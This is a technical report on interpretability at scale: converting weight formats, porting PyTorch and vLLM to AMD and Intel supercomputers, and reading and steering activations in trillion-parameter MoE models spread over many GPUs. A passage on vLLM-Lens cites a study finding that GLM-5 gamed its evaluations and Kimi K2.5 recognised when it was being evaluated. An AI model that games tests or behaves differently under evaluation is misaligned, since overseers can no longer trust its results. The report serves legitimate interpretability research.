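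A simple conversion restores every weight exactly. The software replaces negative zeros with ordinary zeros, leaves all other bits alone and doubles each scale. The inference program vLLM converts FP8 weights to AMD's format on these chips. The developer who contributed the change, gshtras, in *[AMD][FP8] Using MI300 FP8 format on ROCm for block_quant*, called it essential for running DeepSeek V3.

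On Frontier, the choice between the two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, also matters. FP16 normally stores numbers below about 0.00006 (denormals) with reduced precision, but the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility warns that the MI250X's matrix instructions turn them into zeros. The same happens in BF16, but only below about 10⁻³⁸, so it hardly ever matters.

The facility recommends BF16 for machine learning because some models fail to converge when they train in FP16 on these GPUs. Training an SAE is probably more at risk than harvesting, since the corrections in training can be very small. AMD's workaround, which PyTorch applies by default, converts FP16 numbers to BF16 for the intermediate steps and then converts the result back. This loses much of the extra precision that would be the reason to choose FP16.

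### Why four bits don't fit on one Frontier node

A model with exactly one trillion parameters needs the following memory for its weights alone:

| Bits per parameter | Weights | Frontier nodes (512 GB) | Aurora nodes (768 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (BF16) | 2 TB | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 1 | 1 |

On El Capitan, where the CPU shares each node's 512 GB, Frontier's counts are a lower limit.

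One Frontier node is probably too small for the 4-bit model, because real 4-bit models are larger than the size that appears to just fit. Moonshot AI's INT4 files for Kimi K2.7 Code, a later model in the same family, take about 595 GB, according to *Why this model exists*, the page for a BF16 conversion of that model. Those files would not fit even if Frontier's 512 GB are binary gigabytes, which would equal about 550 GB in the units used for file sizes.

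The parameter counts of Kimi K2 Thinking explain the difference. Its 1.01 trillion expert parameters take 507 GB at four bits each. If each group of 32 shares a 16-bit scale, the scales add 63 GB. The roughly 12 billion other parameters add about 24 GB at 16 bits each. The total is 594 GB, almost exactly the size of the K2.7 files.

The model also needs memory for its attention cache, which stores vectors from earlier tokens for use in processing later ones. If Kimi K2 Thinking caches 576 numbers per token in each layer, as DeepSeek V3 does with its similar attention design, the cache takes about 18 GB for 262,144 tokens, which is one text of the maximum length or 64 texts of 4,096 tokens. A buffer for one layer's activations on those tokens takes another 3.8 GB. Temporary results and the communication library also take up memory.

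A group could put some of the experts in the Frontier node's 512 GB of ordinary memory. Each GPU would fetch them over a link that peaks at 36 GB per second, compared with 1.6 TB per second from its own HBM. This might be tolerable in a harvest, where each fetched expert can process thousands of tokens, but it needs extra software. Asking for a second node is much simpler, and two nodes leave about 430 GB free after loading the INT4 weights.

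The INT4 weights fit on one Aurora node and leave about 170 GB free, or about 14 GB on each of its 12 tiles. That should be enough for moderate batch sizes, if the software supports packed INT4 weights on Intel GPUs.

### Converting the weights or unpacking them as needed

The simplest solution is to convert all the weights to BF16 once and save the result. Moonshot AI points users to a tool that does this for Kimi K2 Thinking, and the conversion of K2.7 Code produced a BF16 model that the Transformers library can load. Interpretability code written for 16-bit models then doesn't have to handle packed weights, but the converted weights take up about 3.4 times as much memory.

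The other option is to keep the weights packed in memory and expand them during the calculation. The GPU reads the 4-bit values, multiplies them by their scales, and does the main multiplication in BF16. The lack of INT4 circuits is not much of a disadvantage for Kimi K2 Thinking, because the model uses 16-bit activations and its weights have to be expanded on any GPU.

NVIDIA's test hardware for DeepSeek V4 Pro included its H100 and H200, which have no FP4 arithmetic either. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for training on that generation of chips. The method does the main calculations in FP8 but compresses activations and the traffic between experts to MXFP4, and the paper reports that this did not harm convergence. An interpretability group should be more careful about compressing activations,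 since it wants to measure them.

The table shows the estimated number of nodes each option needs if weights fill at most 85 per cent of the HBM. The estimates use 4.25 bits per parameter for packed Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which slightly understates their size.

| Model | Packed weights | Frontier / Aurora nodes, packed | BF16 weights | Frontier / Aurora nodes, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 TB | 4 / 3 | 5.6 TB | 13 / 9 |
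| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.85 TB | 2 / 2 | 3.2 TB | 8 / 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.6 TB | 2 / 1 | 2.05 TB | 5 / 4 |

On the same assumption, GLM-5.3 would need four nodes on Frontier or three on Aurora in BF16, and Llama 3.1 405B would need two on either machine. Even Kimi K3 in BF16 would take up little more than a thousandth of Frontier.

Packing's effect on speed depends on the task. In decode, the GPUs spend much of their time reading weights. For each token, Kimi K2 Thinking's eight chosen experts per layer take up about 42 GB in BF16 but 12 GB when packed. The parameters that every token uses take up about 21 GB either way, so packing cuts the total from 63 GB to 33 GB. That agrees with Moonshot AI's report that INT4 roughly doubles generation speed. On Frontier, a group would see this gain only if the unpacking code were fast.

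In prefill, both options multiply in BF16 at the same peak rate. Unpacking adds some work, but the GPU can use each expanded weight for many tokens. For harvesting, it is therefore practical to expand one whole layer into a temporary buffer, use it, and overwrite it with the next. One layer's experts take 34 GB in BF16, or about 2 GB per GPU on two Frontier nodes. At peak memory speed, expanding and rereading all the layers would take about 0.2 seconds per batch, though simple code might take several times as long. This overhead would be negligible, because a batch of 262,144 tokens would take nearly two minutes to compute at 5 per cent of peak, the efficiency Yuan and colleagues reached on Frontier. But for steering, the same method would add at least 0.2 seconds to every generated token.

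### Are the activations still the same?

MXFP4 weights convert to BF16 exactly. An FP4 number has at most two significant binary digits, and an MXFP4 scale is a power of two, so scaling changes only the exponent. BF16 holds eight significant binary digits and a very wide range of exponents.

DeepSeek's FP4 weights also convert exactly to FP8, which could be useful on El Capitan. Each small group of FP4 weights has its own scale, while FP8 normally shares one scale across a block of 128 by 128 weights. FP8's two extra exponent bits can encode the differences between the groups' scales, as long as the scales within a block don't differ too much. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model's weights meet this condition.

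Kimi K2 Thinking's INT4 weights convert to BF16 almost exactly. If the scale is a 16-bit number, multiplying it by an INT4 value of 3, 5, 6 or 7 can produce more digits than BF16 can hold. Rounding the result changes the weight by at most 0.4 per cent, far less than the original rounding to INT4 did. Programs that unpack the weights during the calculation often round at this step too.

Activations are a bigger problem for Kimi K3. The released model rounds them to 8 bits before multiplying, while a simple BF16 version would leave them at 16 bits. The BF16 version would be more precise but would not behave exactly like the model Moonshot AI trained and tested. Researchers could reproduce the released model much more closely by rounding each activation to the nearest MXFP8 value and storing the result in BF16, which can represent it exactly. The rounding would take extra time.

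Small differences can also grow in an MoE model. If a token's eighth- and ninth-ranked experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can swap them. The layer's output for that token then changes abruptly, even though the weights are practically identical. An average over many tokens could hide such cases, so a comparison should also record how often the chosen experts differ.

Most published measurements concern the opposite conversion, from a 16-bit model down to fewer bits. They indicate the risk of compressing a model further, for example to fit Kimi on one Frontier node. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) compared steering vectors extracted separately from 16-bit models and their quantized versions. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The scores were 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 for the 4-bit format NF4.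 The Llama model had the lowest 4-bit scores and Gemma the highest.

These numbers look reassuring, but *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) argues that such scores mean little without a measure of sampling noise. A steering vector is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts, and a different sample of texts would give a somewhat different vector. The noise depends on

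κ = nρ²/d

where n is the number of examples, d is the length of the vector, and ρ is the separation between the two sets relative to the spread within them. A low κ means a noisy vector. With Kimi's 7,168 entries and a ρ of 1, it takes 7,168 examples just to bring κ to 1. *Steering Under Compression* used the same text pairs for each version of a model, so shared noise may account for some of the agreement it found.

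*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* proposes splitting the examples in half and computing a vector from each half in the quantized model. If the two vectors are similar to each other but not to the 16-bit model's vector, quantization has changed the direction. If they differ from each other, the estimate is merely noisy.

The same paper cites two results that I would weigh more heavily than the cosine scores when deciding whether to compress a model further.

 

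Duan found that rounding a model to 7-bit integers damaged 18.7 per cent of the active SAE latents, even though the model got better at predicting text, as measured by perplexity. Kadadekar found that INT4 quantization cut models' refusal rates by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of their output held up. A safety group studying refusal in a quantized model could therefore end up explaining behaviour that the quantization had changed.

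Benchmark scores would probably not reveal this. *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4*, one user's conversion of Kimi K2.6, uses FP4 for both weights and activations, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU is 89.05 per cent, only slightly below the original's 89.62. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compared five image models with their INT8 and INT4 versions and found that explanations of the models' decisions changed less in INT8 than in INT4, even where accuracy barely differed.

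Researchers already study trillion-parameter models in 4-bit form. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which investigates hidden computation, used 4-bit versions of DeepSeek V3 and the original Kimi K2 to fit them in the available GPU memory. In the Kimi version, only the routed experts had 4-bit weights, while attention and the shared experts stayed at 16 bits. Other groups had made these versions by compressing the finished models, so they carry a greater risk of misrepresenting the models under study than Kimi K2 Thinking's own INT4 weights do.

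A group that converts a model for Frontier can check the result on a small sample before it starts a harvest. It can use the method from *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026), a project to run a large DeepSeek model on a laptop. The project's software ran real layers once with the original FP4 experts and once with the converted ones, then compared the activations layer by layer. On Frontier, the group should also run the same version twice, because AMD's matrix library can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next unless users turn off the optimization that causes this. The difference between those two runs shows how much variation to expect without any conversion.

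Such a check would also catch loading errors. *Kimi K2.5 REAP50 INT4 W4A16*, the page for a modified Kimi model, warns that some software overlooks the model's quantization settings because they are in an unusual place in its configuration file. The model then loads with its expert weights still packed and produces wrong numbers without an error message.

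## Does interpretability software run on AMD and Intel GPUs?

Most interpretability software is written in Python with PyTorch, a library for building and running neural networks, and PyTorch works on Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan. Code that bypasses PyTorch's standard operations to run faster can cause problems, because developers usually write it for NVIDIA GPUs. A group could probably collect activations from a small model and train an SAE on any of the three machines with modest code changes. The fast inference programs that would help with a trillion-parameter model are less reliable, especially on Frontier.

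### What happens below the Python script

An SAE's encoder, h = ReLU(zE + b), takes one line of PyTorch with no GPU-specific code. PyTorch checks which device holds the data and calls a matching routine from the chip maker's software. On AMD GPUs, that software is ROCm, AMD's counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA. On Intel GPUs, PyTorch's XPU backend calls Intel's libraries. These routines launch kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU.

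PyTorch's AMD version keeps NVIDIA's names, so a script that sends a model to "cuda" runs on an AMD GPU unchanged. The sample scripts in OLCF's *PyTorch on Frontier* do this and also specify "nccl", NVIDIA's communication library, for which PyTorch substitutes AMD's equivalent. On Aurora, users have to replace calls to torch.cuda with torch.xpu, according to ALCF's *PyTorch on Aurora*. That is easy in a short script but tedious in a library that uses "cuda" in dozens of places.

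Custom kernels are harder to move. They combine several steps to reduce memory reads and writes, and a kernel written in CUDA compiles only for NVIDIA GPUs. AMD's own language, HIP, is so similar that tools can convert much of the code, but a converted kernel can still be wrong. GPUs run threads in fixed groups, of 32 on NVIDIA chips and 64 on Frontier's, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. Suppose a CUDA kernel adds 32 numbers by passing values between threads at distances of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first thread then holds the total. In a group of 64 threads, the same steps give the first thread the sum of only the first 32 numbers. If the kernel saves only that thread's value, the result omits half the data and no error message appears.

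PyTorch Geometric, a library for neural networks that process graphs, shows how custom kernels can limit which GPUs software runs on. Its base library uses only PyTorch and runs on Aurora's Intel GPUs. Its optional packages contain custom kernels for CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, so on Aurora they run only on the CPUs, according to ALCF's *PyG on Aurora*. On Frontier, users can install AMD versions of most of these packages because developers have ported the kernels.

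The usual custom kernel in interpretability is a sparse decoder. An SAE with 131,072 latents might have only 64 active for each token. A standard decoder multiplies all 131,072 activations, nearly all of them zero, by their directions. A sparse decoder uses only the 64 active latents, which takes about 2,000 times fewer multiplications. The standard decoder gives the same answer, and using it only roughly doubles the arithmetic in the SAE's forward pass, because the encoder has to compute all 131,072 latents either way.

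Kernels that multiply packed INT4 weights are harder to replace. They depend on how the 4-bit values are arranged in memory and on the chip's matrix instructions, so recompiling an NVIDIA version is rarely enough. A group can avoid these kernels on any of these GPUs by expanding the weights to BF16 with ordinary PyTorch operations.

Developers now write many kernels in Triton, a Python-like language with compilers for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs. A Triton kernel is much more likely to run on DOE's machines than a CUDA kernel, although it may be slow until someone tunes it for the chip.

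### PyTorch on each machine

On Frontier, users install PyTorch's standard AMD packages. OLCF recommends PyTorch 2.10.0 with ROCm 7.1.1, partly because this combination works with FlashAttention, a set of kernels that computes attention without storing its large intermediate tables. Users have to compile the standalone version of FlashAttention themselves. *Overview of AI Stack* (Yin, 2025) reports that FlashAttention gave a speed-up of about 20 per cent and allowed sequences four times as long.

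LLNL, the laboratory that runs El Capitan, also recommends PyTorch's public packages. Its instructions cover El Capitan, the smaller Tuolumne, which has the same MI300A chips, and some systems with the MI250X chips used in Frontier. Users need PyTorch 2.7 or later on all of these machines.

Aurora's users load a module called frameworks, which Argonne builds. Since 28 September 2026, it has contained PyTorch 2.13, a version of Triton for Intel GPUs and vLLM 0.26.1, according to ALCF's log of system updates. Older instructions may be out of date. Intel used to supply much of its GPU support in a separate extension to PyTorch, but ended active development of the extension after version 2.8 and now puts the work into PyTorch itself. ALCF's *PyTorch on Aurora* still imports the extension. It also uses a backend called "ccl" for communication between GPUs, which an update in October 2025 replaced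 with "xccl". The new backend seems sound at a moderate scale, since PyTorch reports that developers used it to pre-train Llama 3 models with about 2,000 processes on Intel GPUs.

Aurora had four major updates between April 2025 and September 2026, and each required users to recompile their programs. The notes for the October 2025 update list a fix for a PyTorch error in broadcasting data between GPUs and a possible new bug in one method of adding values across GPUs. If a harvest starts before an update and finishes after it, its files could contain activations from two software versions. A group should store the version numbers with the data and repeat a small comparison after every update.

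### Inference servers and older chips

An inference server keeps a model loaded and processes many requests together. The two best-known open-source servers are vLLM and SGLang. Researchers can also run a model without a server, using Hugging Face's Transformers library, but Vooturi and colleagues found its MoE code slow on Aurora. A server's faster kernels could save many node-hours on a trillion-parameter model.

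vLLM still supports all three GPUs on paper. vLLM's *GPU* installation guide lists AMD's MI200 series, which includes Frontier's MI250X, as well as the MI300 series and Intel's Data Center GPUs. AMD's own packages are a better indication of where testing goes. AMD's *vLLM inference and serving on ROCm* offers packages up to vLLM 0.29, with instructions for the MI300 and MI350 series and several consumer chips but none for the MI250X. The device list in AMD's *vLLM inference* also includes El Capitan's MI300A and omits the MI250X.

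A group using Frontier would probably have to compile vLLM from source. The vLLM project's prebuilt AMD packages need version 2.35 or later of glibc, a basic Linux library. OLCF's user guide lists Frontier's operating system as SUSE Linux 15.4, which comes with glibc 2.31. Unless Oak Ridge has since upgraded the system, those packages would work only inside a container. The newest source code needs version 13 or later of the GCC compiler, and Frontier has version 14.2, so compiling is possible. However, Kimi K2 Thinking's INT4 kernels are not guaranteed to work on Frontier's GPUs, which date from 2021.

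El Capitan's MI300A gets more attention because it uses the same instruction set as the MI300X, which AMD sells for AI data centres. Even on the MI300X, some models fail, sometimes after loading successfully. In *ROCm/vLLM issues compared to CUDA/vLLM*, a user reports that all the weights of a 120-billion-parameter FP8 model from NVIDIA loaded onto an MI300X, but vLLM then crashed because AMD's matrix library did not support an operation. The user suspected a missing kernel.

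Aurora has the best documentation for large models, even though Intel has moved on to newer products. In November 2025, Intel's vLLM team wrote on the vLLM (2025) blog about Arc Pro B-Series cards, which are much smaller GPUs than Aurora's. Support for Aurora's GPUs has continued, however. vLLM's *GPU* guide now includes ready-made packages for Intel GPUs, which an earlier version lacked, and Argonne maintains its own vLLM build for Aurora.

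ALCF's *Inference with vLLM on Aurora* gives the commands for running Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 on two nodes. This is good evidence that Aurora can serve a very large model, but the guide doesn't report a speed, and Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model without packed weights.

The commands use only eight of the 12 tiles in each node, because the number of slices must divide the model's attention heads evenly. Kimi K2 Thinking has 64 heads, so it can't be cut into 12 slices either. Eight tiles have 512 GB of memory, too little for its 594 GB of packed weights, although the whole node has enough. Researchers could use all 12 tiles by dividing the layers into three stages and cutting each layer into four slices. But ALCF advises making the stages equal, and Kimi's 61 layers don't divide evenly by three (or by two). vLLM has a setting for unequal stages, but researchers would have to test both that setting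 and vLLM's INT4 support on Aurora. *Intel GPU & CPU Enabling Status and Feature Plan* lists INT4 weights as supported on Intel GPUs in general, but doesn't cover this model.

SGLang is a weaker choice for Frontier and Aurora. Its developers have concentrated on AMD's MI300X and later chips, and on Intel's Arc cards. A group should assume that SGLang won't run on Frontier's MI250X or Aurora's GPUs until a test shows that it does.

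### The interpretability libraries

TransformerLens rebuilds a language model in its own code, with a named access point at each step of the computation. The code is mostly standard PyTorch operations, so the brand of GPU matters little. Model size is the bigger obstacle, since the library's users mainly study models that fit on one or a few GPUs.

nnsight instead wraps an existing PyTorch model and lets researchers read or change values inside it. It should run wherever the model does. It can also work with vLLM, but then it depends on vLLM's support for the GPU.

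SAELens trains SAEs and loads published ones. It also relies mainly on standard operations, but researchers using Aurora may have to change parts of the code that assume an NVIDIA GPU. EleutherAI's sparsify, another library for training SAEs, uses a Triton kernel for its sparse decoder and has a plain PyTorch version as a fallback. A group could start with the PyTorch version on any of the three machines and switch to Triton once both give the same results.

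| Software | MI250X (Frontier) | Intel Max (Aurora) | MI300A (El Capitan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | standard packages | Argonne's module | standard packages |
| vLLM | listed, but no AMD package | Argonne's module | AMD package |
| SGLang | unlikely | unlikely | likely |
| TransformerLens, nnsight, SAELens | should run | should run after changes to "cuda" code | should run |
| sparsify | should run | plain decoder should run; Triton needs a test | should run |

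The entries for SGLang and the interpretability libraries are judgements based on how the software works, not results from these machines. A group can do without a library that causes trouble, because PyTorch has its own hooks and a basic harvesting script needs only a few dozen lines.

### Containers, downloads and launch settings

Frontier's compute nodes have no direct internet connection. Jobs can download files through Oak Ridge's proxy server if the user sets the right environment variables, though some Python packages need a slightly different setting. Aurora's jobs also use a proxy. Downloading the model beforehand and running offline is simpler. Argonne keeps the weights of commonly used open-weight models on Aurora's shared storage, so some groups won't need to download them.

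Hugging Face's software saves downloads in the user's home directory by default. On Frontier, that directory is limited to 50 GB, less than a tenth of the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's packed weights. Users have to redirect the download to Orion, Frontier's parallel file system.

Vendors often distribute software as Docker containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. Shared supercomputers generally don't let users run Docker, but Apptainer, which Argonne provides on Aurora, can convert and run many Docker images. A container could solve Frontier's glibc problem, but it wouldn't add kernels the software lacks, so an image with kernels only for the MI300 series would still fail on an MI250X.

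Frontier also requires some setup that newcomers would struggle to guess. Many PyTorch projects start their processes with torchrun, which on Frontier can put all of a node's processes on the same CPU core. In OLCF's tests, a script that normally ran in about 10 seconds took up to 10 minutes this way. OLCF recommends Frontier's own launcher, srun, instead. Jobs on several nodes also need a setting to avoid a deadlock, in which the GPUs wait for each other forever. Large jobs start faster if users first copy their Python software to the drives inside each node.

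### A port in four steps

A group should begin with a small model and add one source of trouble at a time.

1. Install the software and test one GPU. The group starts with the site's recommended PyTorch, adds the interpretability library, and compares a matrix multiplication on the GPU with the same one on the CPU. Installing the library can replace PyTorch with an NVIDIA build. The sign is a version number without "rocm" or "xpu", or an error about a missing file called libcudart.so. vLLM has a similar trap on AMD machines, where the wrong version of Python makes the installer choose the NVIDIA package without a warning.

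2. Reproduce a known small SAE. Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 are a good choice because the smallest Gemma 2 model fits on one GPU. The group first loads a published SAE and checks its reconstruction error and the average number of active latents. If these are far from the published values, the likely cause is the wrong layer, the wrong scaling or a faulty kernel. The group then trains a small SAE of its own with settings that already work on NVIDIA hardware. Invalid numbers in the loss, or many more latents that never activate, suggest a problem in training. If the job is tens of times slower than expected, part of it may be running on the CPU.

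3. Compare activations with an NVIDIA run. Both machines process the same token numbers with the same BF16 weights and save every layer. For each token, the group divides the length of the difference between the two vectors by the length of the original. The two machines won't round BF16 numbers identically, so a difference that grows slowly to a per cent or two in a deep model is no cause for alarm. A sudden jump at one layer suggests a faulty kernel, or in an MoE model a change of experts. A few very large entries often dominate residual-stream vectors and can hide errors in the rest, so the group should repeat the comparison without them. It should also check whether the same SAE latents are active, since that is what the study will use.

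4. Scale up from one node to two, and then to the full model. The group processes the same few hundred texts at each size and compares the results with the saved ones from the previous step. A job that hangs at its first exchange between nodes points to the network settings. Activations that are individually correct but belong to the wrong tokens point to an error in how the program collects results from different GPUs. If speed per node falls sharply, the group should look at the launcher and the communication settings before it requests more nodes.

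The third step catches errors that the others miss. An SAE can learn to reconstruct slightly wrong activations, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the port is correct.

### Perlmutter and Polaris

DOE also has two large NVIDIA machines where a group could skip most of this work. Perlmutter, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has about 1,800 GPU nodes with four A100 GPUs each. Polaris, at Argonne, has 560 nodes of the same type. Polaris is older than Aurora, but Argonne still maintains it and released a new Python module for it in October 2026.

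Their weakness is memory. Each Polaris node has 160 GB of HBM, as do most of Perlmutter's. About 250 of Perlmutter's nodes have 320 GB. ALCF says that a model with about 70 billion parameters usually fits on one Polaris node in a 16-bit format. If weights fill at most 85 per cent of the memory, Kimi K2 Thinking needs these numbers of nodes:

| Weights | 160 GB nodes | 320 GB nodes |
|---|---|---|
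| Packed INT4 (594 GB) | 5 | 3 |
| BF16 (2.05 TB) | 16 | 8 |

A Polaris node peaks at about 1.2 petaflops in BF16, not far below a Frontier node's 1.5, and vLLM has fast INT4 kernels for the A100. Five Polaris nodes may well be a better start than two Frontier nodes for a group that wants to study Kimi K2 Thinking and has no experience with AMD or Intel GPUs. If the group later needs the larger machines, it can use its Polaris results as the NVIDIA reference for checking the port.

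## How are activations read and changed in a model spread over many GPUs?

A hook can copy only what is in the memory of the GPU it runs on. When a whole model fits on one GPU, that includes every activation. In a model split over many GPUs, some activations are held in full on several GPUs, some are on only one, and some are split between GPUs. The residual stream at the end of a layer is the easiest to save because at least one GPU holds the complete vector. Goodfire saved 3 billion of these activations from Kimi K2 Thinking in one night. Steering takes more care because every GPU that holds a copy has to make the same change.

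### Slices of a layer

Dash and colleagues used tensor parallelism inside each Frontier node, with every GPU holding one slice of each matrix. *Distributed Execution, Parallelism & KV Cache Transfer*, a set of study notes on vLLM, describes two ways to cut a matrix. In a cut by columns, each GPU takes the whole input vector and computes some entries of the output. In a cut by rows, each GPU takes some entries of the input and computes a full-length vector that is one part of a sum. An all-reduce operation then adds the parts and gives every GPU the total.

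The feed-forward step normally uses a column cut for its first matrix and a row cut for its second, so the GPUs merge their results only once. Suppose a token's residual-stream vector is (3, 1), and the step's four inner entries are 2, 0, 1 and 4. GPU A computes the first two and GPU B the last two. Each multiplies its entries by its own rows of the second matrix, which gives (2, 0) on GPU A and (4, −2) on GPU B. The all-reduce adds these results, leaving (6, −2) on both GPUs. Each GPU then adds this to the old vector and gets (9, −1).

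Both GPUs thus hold the complete residual-stream vector before and after the step. The inner entries are split between the two GPUs, so a researcher who wants the full set has to gather it from both. In the attention step, each GPU likewise holds the complete outputs of its own attention heads but not those of the other GPU's heads.

The riskiest place for a hook is just before the merge, when GPU A holds only part of the result. Its vector, (2, 0), has the right length and looks like a normal activation. An SAE would train on such vectors without raising an error. Inference servers also often postpone the final addition until the next layer begins, so a hook on a layer's output may read (6, −2), and its code must then add (3, 1).

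### Whole layers and whole experts

Pipeline parallelism, which Dash and colleagues used between nodes, assigns each GPU or group of GPUs a run of consecutive layers called a stage. A complete activation from layer 30 exists only in the stage that contains that layer, so saving it requires no data from other stages. But a researcher who wants activations from layers 10, 30 and 50 may have to collect files from three nodes and match them token by token.

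Expert parallelism spreads the experts over the GPUs without splitting any of them. In vLLM's documentation, "dispatch" means sending a token's vector to its experts, and "combine" means collecting the results. The GPU that handles the token's attention step holds the complete residual-stream vector before the dispatch and after the combine. Between those steps, each expert's GPU holds only that expert's output. Researchers cannot recover the separate contributions from the sum of the outputs.

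Large models usually need a combination of these layouts. *vLLM-Lens*, a vLLM add-on from the UK AI Security Institute, can save and change residual-stream activations under all of them. Its developers ran Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter successor to Kimi K2 Thinking, on four nodes with four NVIDIA H100s each. Each node held a quarter of the layers, with every layer split across the node's four GPUs. Evaluating three lie-detection probes (small classifiers that read activations) on 371 samples took 4 minutes 26 seconds. The same evaluation took 3 minutes 22 seconds for DeepSeek V3.2 on four nodes and 5 minutes 43 seconds for GLM-5 on five.

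These runs are good evidence that interpretability methods work on a trillion-parameter model spread over several nodes, although they used NVIDIA GPUs and small datasets. The developers justify studying such models by citing a 2026 study by Read and colleagues. It found signs that GLM-5 gamed its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 recognised when it was being evaluated, but did not find the same behaviour in smaller models.

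### Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published on the company's own blog in February 2026, describes a much larger job. The post explains the engineering clearly enough to follow, but it omits the GPU model and the number format of the weights. An outside group would need both to check the reported speed.

1. Choosing prefill. Goodfire prepared all the texts in advance, including responses that the model had generated earlier, so the harvest needed no decode.
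2. Modifying the server. The engineers made their own version of SGLang, which split the model over eight GPUs. They left out support for CUDA graphs, recorded sequences of GPU operations that a server replays to save time. Replaying mostly speeds up decode, and it makes it difficult to add hooks that run only under certain conditions.
3. Capturing after the merge. The code took the residual stream after the GPUs had merged a layer's feed-forward output and added it to the running total. No gathering was necessary.
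4. Copying within the GPU. The code copied each batch of vectors to a staging buffer, an area of GPU memory set aside beforehand. This is quick because the data never leaves the GPU, and the model could continue with the next layer.
5. Copying to the host. The code also put a short record in a queue, with the location of the vectors, their source, and a signal for when the copy in step 4 was complete. A separate CPU thread waited for the signal and moved the vectors to the node's ordinary memory while the GPU kept computing.
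6. Reconstructing the source. Another thread worked out which token each vector came from, compressed the data and wrote it to disk.

The last step is necessary because an inference server joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long list to keep the GPUs busy, and cuts long texts into chunks. If the second chunk of a text starts after token 4,096, the tenth vector of that chunk belongs to token 4,106. A mistake in matching vectors to tokens would be hard to notice during SAE training, which shuffles the vectors. Researchers would see it later, when they looked up the texts on which a latent was strongest and found the wrong ones.

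Goodfire reports processing 14,000 tokens a second on one eight-GPU node. At that speed, ten nodes process 3 billion tokens in just under six hours, which agrees with the company's figure. Goodfire says a simpler method on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. The activations from one layer took up about 33 TB after compression, compared with 43 TB in uncompressed BF16.

Each node produced only about 0.2 GB of activations per second, far below the 36 GB per second peak of Frontier's links between CPU and GPU. The staging buffer and extra threads are there to keep the GPUs from waiting for a copy or a disk after every batch, not to make up for limited bandwidth. A group on a DOE machine would therefore need the same arrangement even with much faster links, and it would also need storage for the files.

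*vLLM-Lens* is a public alternative that uses similar bookkeeping. In a test on one GPU with a 30-billion-parameter model, saving one layer's activations made vLLM about 20 per cent slower, but it was still 8 times faster than hooks in Hugging Face's Transformers and 45 times faster than TransformerLens. The developers acknowledge that the comparison may have favoured their tool because they had tuned it on the same cluster. vLLM-Lens keeps activations in CPU memory until a request finishes and then returns them to the user, so collecting activations from billions of tokens would need a separate writer like Goodfire's.

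### What mixture-of-experts models add

Researchers studying an MoE model may also need to record which experts processed each token, which takes little storage. Kimi K2 Thinking routes each token to eight experts in each of its 60 MoE layers. At two bytes for an expert's number and two for its weight, this takes 32 bytes per token in each layer and 1.9 KB across all 60, about 13 per cent of the 14 KB for one residual-stream vector. Saving the router's scores for all 384 experts in every MoE layer would take about 46 KB per token.

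The activations inside the experts are harder to get. If each expert has 2,048 inner entries, the eight chosen ones produce 16,384 numbers per token in a single layer, more than twice as many as the residual stream holds. Tensor parallelism over eight GPUs leaves each GPU with only 256 of an expert's 2,048 entries, while expert parallelism keeps them all on one GPU, which makes individual experts easier to study. But fast MoE kernels often process many experts in one operation, and a PyTorch hook can't reach the values inside it. Both Goodfire's harvest and *vLLM-Lens* record the residual stream, so a group that wanted expert activations would have to add its own capture code.

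The experts also receive different numbers of tokens. If the router used them all equally, each would process one token in 48, or about 62 million of Goodfire's 3 billion. An expert that receives only one token in a thousand would process 3 million. If an SAE for a single expert needed 50 million activations, the average expert would supply them after 2.4 billion tokens, and the rarely used one after 50 billion.

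Researchers can save compute by first recording only the router's choices, then harvesting activations from the texts that use the rare expert most. This sample no longer represents ordinary text, so they should say so when they report how often a latent is active. Even with plenty of data, comparisons between experts need care. The router sends each expert different tokens, so a difference between their activations may come from the tokens rather than the experts.

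### Steering and patching

In the two-GPU example, both GPUs hold (9, −1) after the merge. If a steering edit adds (1, 1), both must change their copy to (10, 0). If only GPU A does so, the next layer combines one half computed from (10, 0) with another computed from (9, −1), and the result matches neither the original model nor the steered one. If both GPUs add the edit before the merge, the all-reduce adds it twice, for a total of (2, 2), and with eight GPUs the edit would have eight times its intended strength.

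*vLLM-Lens* applies a steering vector on every GPU that shares a layer but saves activations from only one of them, because each holds an identical copy. With pipeline parallelism, only the stage that contains the chosen layer applies the vector. An edit to a single attention head should be applied only on the GPU that computes that head.

Activation patching works in almost the same way. Researchers run the model on one prompt, save an activation, and substitute it for the corresponding activation in a run on another prompt. If the answer changes to match the first prompt, the activation carried information that affects the answer. In an MoE model, either kind of edit can make later routers choose different experts. Researchers can repeat the run with the original expert choices fixed to see how much of the effect depends on that change.

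The place where a concept is easiest to detect in a model may be a poor place to change it. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained lenses, small add-ons that translate an activation into the model's next-token predictions. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the lenses detected the least toxicity in the outputs of the feed-forward steps, but changing those outputs reduced toxic text the most. Changing the inputs to the same steps made the text more toxic, even though the lenses detected a lot of toxicity there. The comparison covers only six types of location, too few to establish a general rule, but it is a reason to choose software that can read and change more than the residual stream.

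Goodfire reports using SAE latents and the same modified server to steer Kimi K2 Thinking while the model was writing out its reasoning. The post gives no speed or success rate. In an interview with the technology podcast Latent Space, Goodfire demonstrated a latent for "Gen-Z slang" that changed the model's style without disrupting its tool use.

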